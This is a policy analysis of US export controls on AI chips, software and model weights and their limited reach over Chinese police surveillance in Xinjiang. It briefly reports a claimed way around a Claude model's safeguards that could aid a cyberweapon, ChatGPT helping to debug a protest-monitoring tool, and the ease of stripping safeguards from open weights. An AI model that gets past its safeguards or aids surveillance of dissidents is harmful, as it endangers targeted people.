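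A rule that took effect on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) also reflects these strategic aims. Until then, BIS had generally refused licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if a chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and it may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

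None of these conditions mentions human rights, although separate controls on end users and end uses still apply. One of them might help to identify police customers, because the applicant has to list all remote users in China, Russia, Belarus and five other places. The buyer must also have procedures to keep out unauthorised users. If a data centre in China planned to rent H200s to a police bureau, an honest applicant who knew of the plan would name the bureau, and BIS could refuse the licence. However, the exporter relies on the buyer for this information.

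The limits may still constrain surveillance that relies on large AI models. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, but an RTX 4060 has only 8, so a contractor would need at least 18 RTX 4060s just to hold the model, and the cards would spend much of their time exchanging data. Developers can partly avoid this by compressing the model or using a smaller one, usually with some loss of quality.

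Suppose a security service wants to use this model to read 10 million messages a day, each with 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the service would need roughly 3,200 trillion operations a second. An H200 can theoretically perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 33 of them would be enough even if each ran at a tenth of that speed. Losing access to these chips would affect the service more than it would affect a face recognition customer, but the service would not need many of them.

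Training such a model from scratch is much harder. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 2,000 H200s about three months, assuming they reached 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The limits can delay or prevent a project like this. But a police contractor can download an open-weight model instead, so the limits reduce what the police can do only if they also slow down the developers of those models.

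### The plan for 115,000 chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in at least three dozen data centres in Xinjiang and the neighbouring province of Qinghai. These plans are the largest reported test of the limits in this part of China. According to Kondi, who cites the Bloomberg report, the chips were subject to US export controls at the time.

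The plans show that companies hoped to get restricted chips, but not that they received any. A company may announce a large project to win the land or subsidies that, according to Kondi, Chinese local governments offer data centre developers. It may also have to use Chinese chips instead. Kondi suggests several reasons why project documents in Xinjiang still specify American technology. For example, new systems may have to work with older American equipment, or the authorities may expect US policy to change or smuggled chips to be available.

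The purpose of the chips is also unclear. Face searches alone could not explain an order of this size, since about 21 H200s would be enough for the imaginary city. Xinjiang has cheap land, cheap energy and a cool climate, and Kondi describes remote data centres there as suitable for training algorithms, including those used in predictive policing. But such data centres can also train models for ordinary companies in eastern China, so chips in Xinjiang are not necessarily used for surveillance of people there.

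If most of the chips never arrived, the limits held back large-scale computing in a region where the police could have benefited from it. If they did arrive, someone evaded the limits or obtained licences. Since January 2026, a Chinese buyer may be able to import an H200 legally, so a chip delivered now would not by itself prove smuggling.

Smaller purchases are better documented. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. The chips often came in large orders with many other products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. A state research institute, for instance, awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s to a company that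 was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

The count covers one type of buyer over six and a half months, so it cannot show how many restricted chips reach China. Some of the group's examples are also weaker than others. In one, the university had not yet awarded the tender, which was for ten RTX 4090s and two data centre chips. Another is a facial recognition server for Minzu University in Beijing, which specialises in ethnic minorities. C4ADS does not name the server's chips, and the server could have worked with unrestricted ones.

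Small-scale smuggling matters more for surveillance than for the military competition that concerns BIS. A few dozen smuggled chips would hardly help a company that needs thousands to train a leading AI model, but they could run a city's face searches or analyze millions of messages a day.

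## Export rules for software, online services and AI models

The Nvidia card in Huawei's 2018 test needed Megvii's software to single out Uyghur faces. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover software as well as chips, but a software vendor's duties depend heavily on how it delivers the product. A police bureau can get the same face search delivered in several ways, some of which do not count as exports.

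### Four ways to deliver a face search

Suppose Alder, the recognition vendor in the invented sale, is American, and Birch, Cedar and the police bureau are all in the same foreign country. Alder can license its program to Birch, publish the source code (the text its programmers wrote), run the search as an online service, or offer the model's weights (its trained parameters) for download.

| Delivery | Does an export occur? | Does Alder need a licence? | What happens when Cedar passes it on? |
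|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed software | Yes | Only if the product, destination, buyer or end use requires one | The EAR still apply |
| Published source code | Not under the EAR | No | Cedar may pass the code on freely |
| Online service | Not of software, on BIS's long-standing view | Usually not | No re-export of software occurs |
| Downloadable weights | Yes if Alder sends them privately, but not under the EAR if it publishes them | As for licensed software if private, none if published | As for licensed software if private, free if published |

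Alder exports its licensed program whether it ships a disc abroad or sends a file. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Giving source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, but the rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which vendors usually sell programs.

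An export does not always need a licence. In 2024, BIS proposed adding facial recognition to its control list. Even without that addition, another entry, such as the one for encryption, may cover the program. If none does, Alder's duties depend mainly on where the program is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. When Birch sells the program to Cedar in the same country, the EAR treat the sale as an in-country transfer. Sending it to a third country would be a re-export. American software remains subject to the EAR in both cases, so Birch and Cedar may need a licence even though neither is American.

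Publishing the source code takes it out of the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official text of the rule, this applies to unclassified software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. There are exceptions for some encryption software and files for making firearms, but not for surveillance software. A contractor could therefore download Alder's published code even if the contractor were on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which exports of US-controlled items need a licence.

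The outcome is less clear if Alder posts the code under a licence that forbids passing it to the police. That condition might count as a restriction on further dissemination, in which case the code would not be "published". A vendor that tried to prevent abuse could then have more export duties than one that allowed any use.

The main text on online services is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), a letter to a company about an arrangement in which foreign users sent data to a program on an American server and got the results back. BIS found no export of software, and so no basis for requiring a licence, even if the users worked for a foreign government. The company had asked about a class of encryption software that many foreign governments would have needed a licence to download. The same reasoning would apply if Cedar bought access to Alder's service and built it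 into the police platform.

This freedom has limits. In its earlier opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) noted that a provider may still be exporting if it sends the customer software or unpublished manuals. A provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile projects or chemical or biological weapons, and "knowledge" included awareness that this was highly probable. BIS did not mention a similar requirement for services that assist repression. It also told the company that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. The November 2026 rule on remote access concerns advanced chips and servers, so it would not affect a face search that Alder ran on ordinary hardware.

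### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights anywhere. BIS would normally refuse, but companies in 18 destinations, mostly close allies, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security requirements. The entry also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology.

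BIS chose the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of what the model can do. It did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It feared that a single leak of the largest models' weights would be irreversible, since anyone who stole them could copy them and send them anywhere.

The preamble named mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI. It also noted that BIS had cited the surveillance of citizens when it introduced the chip limits in October 2022, so curbing surveillance was originally at least a secondary aim of those limits.

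But the threshold was far above what most police work requires. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its parameters times its training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

or about 6 per cent of the threshold. Face recognition needs much less. If a developer trains a network on 10 million photographs, shows it each one 20 times and uses 90 billion operations each time, the total is 1.8 × 10¹⁹, more than five million times below the threshold.

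The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and judged that for now the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Its examples of those benefits included small groups that study AI safety and small companies that had built some of the best translation tools on open models. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal them.

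Another exemption would have mattered more to an integrator. According to the preamble, it covered private models made by training an open model further, provided the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a set amount, whichever was higher. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of police files would take a contractor about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the first figure. The contractor could then have exported the resulting private model without needing a licence under this entry.

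BIS added no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces, which let other software send requests to a model. It wanted foreign users to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. A police contractor abroad could therefore have rented access to a model whose weights it could not import.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. This was not yet a formal repeal, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Commerce described the rescission as "announced" in one version of the announcement and "initiated" in another, and later confirmed that the rule was still on the books. The November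 2026 rule formally repealed it, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. In practice, no exporter ever had to comply with the weights entry.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the same department used export controls to cut off access to two AI models already in use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice.

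The order had nothing to do with policing. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had already used such letters in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually concerned dealings with particular customers in China, whereas this one covered every foreign national worldwide.

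The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when the risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. The second ground fits a worldwide ban poorly because it concerns a specific group of countries.

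The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a foreign person's inspection of an item releases technology only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is unconvinced by the possible reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

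Rozenshtein also suggests that some of an AI model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. That theory would be little help against police surveillance, because a summary of a dissident's messages, however harmful, is not technical information about making or using a controlled product.

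On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter, which let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned the next day, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A customer with staff in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

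For 18 days, Commerce exercised a power over online software that its own published opinions suggest it does not have. It acted quickly, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Mayer Brown reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that legislators think BIS would need more authority to control remote access. But a company that ignores such a letter risks penalties, so it will probably comply before any court decides whether BIS has that authority.

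A future letter could bar a vendor from serving a particular police bureau or its contractor, which would be closer to how BIS had used such letters for chips. The vendor would still have to work out which account belonged to the bureau or contractor. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, and a bureau that uses a model through an integrator's account may be even harder to identify.

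### Language models in police and censorship products

Evidence that police use language models is newer and thinner than the evidence on cameras. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) reports that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. It also describes the use of AI at every stage of China's criminal justice system, from policing to the courts.

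In an experiment for the study, ASPI gave Chinese models 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found controls at several layers of the systems. This is direct evidence that the models censor pictures as well as text, but it does not show that any police force has bought the models.

Monitoring minority languages is closer to police work. Older surveillance tools often handle these languages badly, and a language model could let one officer search conversations that once required a team of translators. *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats this as an existing harm, not just a risk. But the entry classifies news coverage of ASPI's findings, so it does not independently confirm them.

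In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. According to OpenAI, the tool itself appeared to run at least partly on an open-weight model from Meta, another American company. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and others considered "high-risk".

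These reports show what people asked ChatGPT to do. OpenAI could see only the chats, so it could not confirm that a police force had received either product. It also chose which cases to publish, so the reports cannot show how common such requests are.

### Blocking an account and recalling a copy

OpenAI could stop serving the people behind the monitoring tool, but Meta could not recall the model they had downloaded. The vendor of a hosted model can close an account, refuse certain requests or keep records that help establish what happened, but it cannot undo help it has already given. For example, if ChatGPT fixed a bug in the tool, the repaired code kept working after the ban.

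The developer of an open-weight model makes its main decision before release. Afterwards it can decline to publish the next version, but a police force that has the old one can keep running it, and the force's contractor can train it further on police files. BIS warned in 2025 that access to the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. A licence that forbids repressive use gives the developer a possible legal claim, but it does not stop the police from using the model.

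Closed weights can be as hard to recall as open ones. If a developer installs a private model on the police bureau's own servers with no expiry date, it has no more technical control over the model than the publisher of an open one. But if Cedar runs an open model on rented servers, the cloud provider that owns them can shut the police system down, even if it had no part in making the model.

### Should governments control the software?

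A program's functions can reveal more about the buyer's plans than a graphics card does. A licensing officer could tell from a description of Megvii's "Uyghur alert" what it was for. Requiring a licence to export such a function would harm few legitimate customers. Vendors also keep updating their software, and each new version they send abroad is another export, so a government could cut off a police bureau's updates even if it had missed the first sale.

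Copying weakens any such control. Landasoft had access to IBM's i2 software as an authorised agent and later built its own product from it. A licence requirement can prevent the first delivery and deny repairs and updates to an illegal copy, but it cannot remove the copy. A capable developer may not need to steal a face recognition network, because training one takes little computing power.

Open research is harder to regulate. Harvard Law Review connects the exemption for published software with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Academic researchers publish the methods behind face recognition, and requiring a licence for these methods would also affect people who test the technology for bias or design defences against it. BIS could use a narrower rule, like its firearms exception to the exemption, which covers only files that are ready to load into a machine that makes the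 weapon or its frame. A similar exception for ready-to-run programs that sort faces by ethnicity would not affect most research, though it would not stop anyone outside the United States from publishing such a program.

Chinese substitutes limit what American rules can achieve in China. ASPI's evidence largely concerns Chinese models, and algorithms from the Chinese developer Cloudwalk are among the most accurate in NIST's face recognition tests. BIS accepted in 2025 that controls on general-purpose models less capable than the leading ones would be ineffective because models from other countries would remain available. This argument is weaker where a customer depends on a particular foreign program, as engineers said the police in Xinjiang did, or where a hosted model is clearly better than anything the police can download.

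The June order showed how a broad control can harm ordinary users. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argued that the cut-off hurt people who defend computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. A ban on all foreign users would also take useful tools from the journalists and activists whom repressive governments watch.

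These objections are strong against requiring export licences for general-purpose models to prevent police abuse. They are weaker against controls on programs with an openly discriminatory function, or on custom work and hosted services for named security agencies. More broadly, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published in ASPI's magazine The Strategist, calls on democracies to regulate AI together against abuse by governments. Cooperation would help most with specialised products that only a few countries make.

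## United States controls on end users and end uses

Controls on end users and end uses can apply to face recognition sales that a limit on chip speed does not cover. The EAR contain several such controls, but most concern weapons, armed forces or organisations that BIS has named, and none covers repressive policing in general.

### One sale, three transactions

Suppose Alder, the American recognition vendor in the invented sale, again sells its library through Birch, but Birch is now in Singapore. Birch sells the library to Cedar, an integrator in China, which installs it for a city's police bureau. Alder's delivery to Birch is an export, Birch's delivery to Cedar is a re-export, and Cedar's delivery to the bureau is an in-country transfer, a term that also covers a change of end use.

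The table compares Alder's library with a fingerprint-matching program, which BIS treats as crime-control equipment. It assumes that no other entry on the control list applies and that no military buyer is involved.

| Transaction | Licence for the face recognition library? | Licence for the fingerprint program? |
|---|---|---|
| Export, Alder to Birch | Only if Alder knows that the library is going to a buyer on the Entity List | Yes |
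| Re-export, Birch to Cedar | Only if Cedar or the bureau is on the Entity List | Yes |
| In-country transfer, Cedar to the bureau | Only if Cedar or the bureau is on the Entity List | Not under the crime-control rule, but an earlier licence may limit who can receive the program |

If Alder knows that Birch will send the library on to China, Alder has to follow the rules for China, not those for Singapore. If Birch is buying for stock and has no customer yet, checking the next buyer is mainly Birch's job.

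The bureau can also make a transfer while keeping the item, because a change of end use counts as a transfer. Switching from searching for missing people to searching for protesters is such a change. But the EAR do not make repression a forbidden end use in itself, whereas the European Union has a catch-all control for surveillance items. The bureau would therefore need a licence only if some other rule applied, and BIS could hardly make a Chinese police force apply for one.

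### Crime-control licences and the human rights review

The crime-control rules cover equipment such as polygraphs, fingerprint systems, police infrared viewers and some shotguns. An exporter needs a licence to send these items to the listed countries even if it knows nothing about the buyer. Under the current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security will generally look favourably on applications unless there is civil disorder in the country or region, or a risk that someone will use the items to violate human rights.

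In October 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its human rights review of licence applications from crime control items to almost all other controlled goods (*Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons*, 2020). The review now applies if the buyer could use the item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". An application to send H200 chips to a Chinese data centre should therefore get a human rights review, even though the special conditions for those chips do not mention one.

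However, the review created no new licence requirement. The chip limits did not require a licence to supply graphics cards to the school in Yanqi, so an official would have had no application to review.

### When a company "knows"

Many end-user controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the buyer or the use. Under the Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security can infer this awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. A company that tells its distributors never to name their customers is therefore taking a legal risk.

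Under BIS guidance, exporters should watch for "red flags", such as a buyer who will not explain what a product is for, and resolve them before shipping. Without a red flag, an exporter can generally rely on what its customer says. If Birch orders 2,000 licences for "commercial security", Alder may have no duty to ask more. But if Birch then asks for help connecting the library to a police watchlist, Alder has to ask who the end user is.

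The UN Guiding Principles call on companies to look for serious risks before a warning sign appears, so a sale can be lawful under the EAR and still fall short of the Principles.

BIS has punished companies for missing or ignoring warning signs. In July 2025 it settled with Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, over sales to a Chinese customer, Central South CAD Center. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" that the customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers had identified the red flags and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to another associated firm. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties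 and forfeitures of $140 million.

The law firm also describes two cases in which the rules applied outside the United States. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports from South Korea. It had moved assembly and testing there and wrongly concluded that the machines were no longer American under the EAR. In June, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software produced in Germany using American technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would use them.

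These three cases, none of which concerned police surveillance, show that the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose large penalties on companies that deal with buyers the rules already cover, and that it increasingly does so. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* puts its civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million. But a vendor that sells to a repressive police bureau does not violate an end-user control unless the control covers that bureau.

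### The limits of naming end users

The Entity List is the main way the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop sales to a particular police force. In October 2019, BIS listed the regional police in Xinjiang and a number of local bureaus there, along with companies including Hikvision and Megvii. By July 2024, it had listed 103 entities on human rights grounds, according to BIS.

Those 103 entities are few compared with the number of possible buyers. China alone has about 2,800 counties and urban districts, most with their own police bureau, and some of the 103 are companies. BIS has to identify each entity, and representatives of several government departments have to agree to list it. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 entities for all reasons in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026.

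A listing can also cover a reseller. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send these firms anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS could list a distributor that supplies a repressive police force in the same way, without first proving a violation.

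But a listed company can often buy through a company with another name. BIS had long applied a listing only to the names and addresses on the list, so a subsidiary could buy what its parent could not, although its link to the parent might be a red flag. On 30 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed parties. If one listed party owned 30 per cent of a foreign company and another owned 25 per cent, the two stakes would add up to 55 per cent, so exporters would have to treat that company as listed. The Wire China estimated that the rule brought more than 20,000 companies under the restrictions.

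The affiliates rule applied for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in response to trade negotiations with China. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. In a matching concession, China suspended its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The affiliates rule is therefore not in force, and whether it returns may depend more on the trade talks than on how any police force behaves.

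### China Telecom Xinjiang

Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would probably not cover China Telecom Xinjiang, the second case study in *Hardwired Repression*. The company is a wholly owned subsidiary of China Telecom and has data centres in Urumqi, Aksu, Hami and Korla.

The United States has put the parent company, China Telecom, on two lists. One stops Americans from trading its public securities, and the other bars it from US government contracts. Kondi notes that neither has much effect on the Xinjiang subsidiary, which has no publicly traded shares and is unlikely to seek such contracts. Neither list stops an American company from selling the subsidiary a server. The affiliates rule would not stop the sale either, because it covers subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, the list of military end users or certain sanctions lists. Kondi found that China Telecom was not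 on the Entity List and described no other listing that would trigger the rule.

The subsidiary's contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps show what such a server might do. One is a four-year contract to build and maintain a server facility for a statistics bureau. Another covers an equipment room for the Corps' education bureau and the institutions under it, including vocational schools. The most expensive, worth about 7.6 million yuan ($1.1 million), is for a medical insurance platform. The company also serves a customer called "A Unit", a name Chinese authorities generally use for military or intelligence bodies.

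These contracts show close ties to a sanctioned organisation that runs police forces, but statistics and health insurance are not in themselves repressive. The data could help the police only if someone connected it to their systems, as the authorities have done with other records in Xinjiang. The case for listing the company therefore depends mostly on whom it serves. Kondi recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, which would require a licence for American hardware, software and technology sent to any of them.

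Listing the whole group would also affect equipment for millions of ordinary phone customers. BIS could list only the Xinjiang subsidiary, but the parent could then buy the equipment and pass it on. This in-country transfer to a listed company would need a licence, but BIS could enforce that requirement only if it found out about the transfer. A Xinjiang delivery address on an order from the parent would at least be a clear red flag to an American vendor who saw it.

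### The proposal of July 2024

In December 2022 Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over what Americans do for foreign security services as well as foreign military intelligence. Senator Ron Wyden wrote the original amendment, according to a BIS press release. In July 2024 BIS proposed a control that would have covered police forces as a group.

Under the proposal, an exporter would have needed a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List if it knew that the item was intended, even in part, for a "foreign-security end user" of certain countries. The proposal covered countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and those that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism or embargoes unilaterally. The control list includes many ordinary computers and processors that normally need no licence for China, so the proposal would have greatly expanded licence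 requirements.

The definition of a foreign-security end user had three parts:

- Government and other bodies with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from the national ministry down to a city bureau.
- Anyone else who performs such functions. This could include private contractors, data centres, forensic laboratories, prisons, labour camps and "reeducation facilities".
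- Any organisation that BIS marked as such on the Entity List, with a note known as footnote 8.

If Cedar ran the camera control centre for the police, it would probably have fallen under the second part. If it only installed the equipment, the police bureau would still have been the end user, so a vendor that knew about the project would have needed a licence either way. The school in Yanqi is harder to classify. It monitors its students closely, and a body with police powers runs it, but an exporter could have argued that it was simply a school.

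The proposal did not apply to civilian fire, ambulance and search-and-rescue services. BIS would have reviewed licence applications case by case and normally refused those that posed an unacceptable risk of human rights violations. It could also have notified an individual exporter that an item not on any control list needed a licence because of the risk that a particular end user would receive it.

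A separate part covered help from Americans, even when no American product was involved. For example, an American engineer who serviced a Chinese-made police server might have needed a licence. This part applied only to organisations marked with footnote 8, so BIS would still have had to name each one.

### Facial recognition as a controlled item

BIS also proposed to add facial recognition systems, software and technology to the crime-control entries. Exporters would have needed a licence for many more countries, including Nepal, which is not under a US arms embargo. They would have needed one even if they did not know that the police were the buyer. This would have closed the main gap in the invented sale, because Alder would have needed a licence to export the library from the United States.

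According to the proposal's explanation, the new control was for systems specially designed for "mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". The draft entries were broader, covering "facial recognition systems" and software specially designed to match facial features. They exempted products that only detect a face, that authenticate a person, or that let someone into a device or building. Alder's library can do both verification and identification, so the draft wording would probably have covered it, even though Alder had not designed it specially for crowds.

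The exemption for access control was also somewhat ambiguous. The Hikvision terminals specified for Yanqi control entry to buildings but also report students who break a curfew. The seller of a similar American terminal could have argued that the draft entry exempted it because it helps people enter a building. BIS could have replied that its explanation exempted only systems that "merely restrict" access by checking that a person is authorised. Final wording based on whether a product records people's movements would have better resolved this ambiguity.

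BIS asked for public comments on surveillance exports in July 2020 and received 22. Eleven favoured controls on end uses and end users instead of longer lists of products. Exporters argued that surveillance products are common and have many harmless uses, and some mentioned airports and cars that recognise their owners. They also argued that broad controls could hold back American technology and that a list soon goes out of date. Other commenters described governments that use facial recognition to track people and link their actions to biometric profiles.

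The exporters' objections are reasonable for cameras and processors but weaker for software that searches a crowd. An end-user control can miss sales through resellers, so the two kinds of control together would have covered some sales that either one alone would have missed.

### A proposal that BIS seems to have withdrawn

BIS extended the deadline for comments on the proposal from 27 September to 15 October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election. It never finalized the proposal and, on the best available evidence, withdrew it in 2025.

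That evidence comes from summaries of the Commerce Department's plans for new rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket* lists a proposal, due in July 2024, to add and remove items controlled for crime-control reasons. The law firm's later summary, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists as withdrawn a proposal with the same description. Neither summary gives a rule number, so the two entries can be matched only by wording and date. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) supports the match, because its list of pending rules includes the companion proposal on military and intelligence end users but not the one on police.

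The 2024 plans also included a rule for sales in which the company receiving the goods is not the end user and the end user is unknown, as when a vendor sells to a distributor for stock. The firm's later summary does not list the rule as planned, completed or withdrawn, so its status is unclear.

Industry had opposed the police proposal. The US Chamber of Commerce told BIS that the proposal would "slow business considerably" and probably make companies lose customers who posed no national security or human rights concern. The quotation is from an October 2025 Associated Press (AP) investigation, which Broadband Breakfast republished as *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*. BIS expected fewer than 200 licence applications, which would take less than 98 hours in total to fill in at its estimate of 29.4 minutes each (200 × 29.4 ÷ 60).

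Both could be right, because the estimate leaves out most of the work. A company would have to check thousands of orders to find the few that needed a licence, and it might lose some customers to suppliers that asked fewer questions. But the low estimate also suggests that BIS did not expect the rule to stop much ordinary trade. The knowledge standard may be another reason the estimate is low, since a vendor that does not know its reseller is supplying the police will not apply for a licence.

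### How Washington helped to sell the technology

After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the United States largely stopped exports of items such as helmets, shields and batons to the Chinese police. American regulators later warned sex shops against shipping novelty handcuffs to China. Lawmakers introduced bills to extend the restrictions to newer policing technology in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013, but all failed. The Commerce Department considered adding biometric devices in 2008 and tried to tighten controls on surveillance products in 2014 and 2015, with little success.

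The AP article in Broadband Breakfast found that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, repeatedly allowed American companies to sell technology to Chinese police and surveillance companies, and sometimes helped them do so. The Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's export promotion arm, introduced vendors to Chinese security agencies for more than a decade. In 2007 the department held a $35 webinar on selling to the Chinese security market. In 2010 Jon Huntsman, then the US ambassador, led a business mission to Xinjiang, a year after deadly unrest and mass arrests there.

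Archived government web pages and other official documents support these findings. The evidence of active help is strongest for the Bush and Obama years. For later administrations, AP mostly documents sales they failed to stop, although the first Trump administration sanctioned several surveillance companies. AP also reports that technology and telecom companies and their trade associations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbyists who worked on China trade bills. Those lobbyists also worked on other issues, so the total does not show how much went toward opposing surveillance controls.

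Former officials told AP why they had found it hard to write a rule. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran export controls under Obama, asked whether the United States should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 would store data about a dissident. Kevin Wolf began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in 2016, but his colleagues thought it too complicated. He said that 99 per cent of the uses of such products were "perfectly benign" and that a ban on cameras that can read faces would "blow up international trade". These are good arguments against controlling every camera, but they don't explain why the government helped vendors find police customers.

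Nvidia told AP that a ban on American computing in commercial markets "only benefits foreign competition". Intel said it follows export control policies. AMD, the White House and the Commerce and State Departments did not respond. Wyden and Chris Smith, a Republican congressman who introduced the 2006 bill, both blamed industry money for the lack of progress.

Vendors from that period have a partial excuse, since the government's encouragement let them reasonably believe that the sales were lawful and even welcome. But a company that used an official service to meet Chinese security agencies can hardly claim that it did not expect the police to use its products.

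### Checks after shipment

C4ADS proposes requiring exporters or officials to find out where a product went. Post-shipment checks are currently discretionary, and Kondi recommends making them mandatory for dual-use technology bound for entities in regions with documented atrocity crimes. Kondi also recommends clearer liability for exporters whose hardware reaches military or intelligence bodies.

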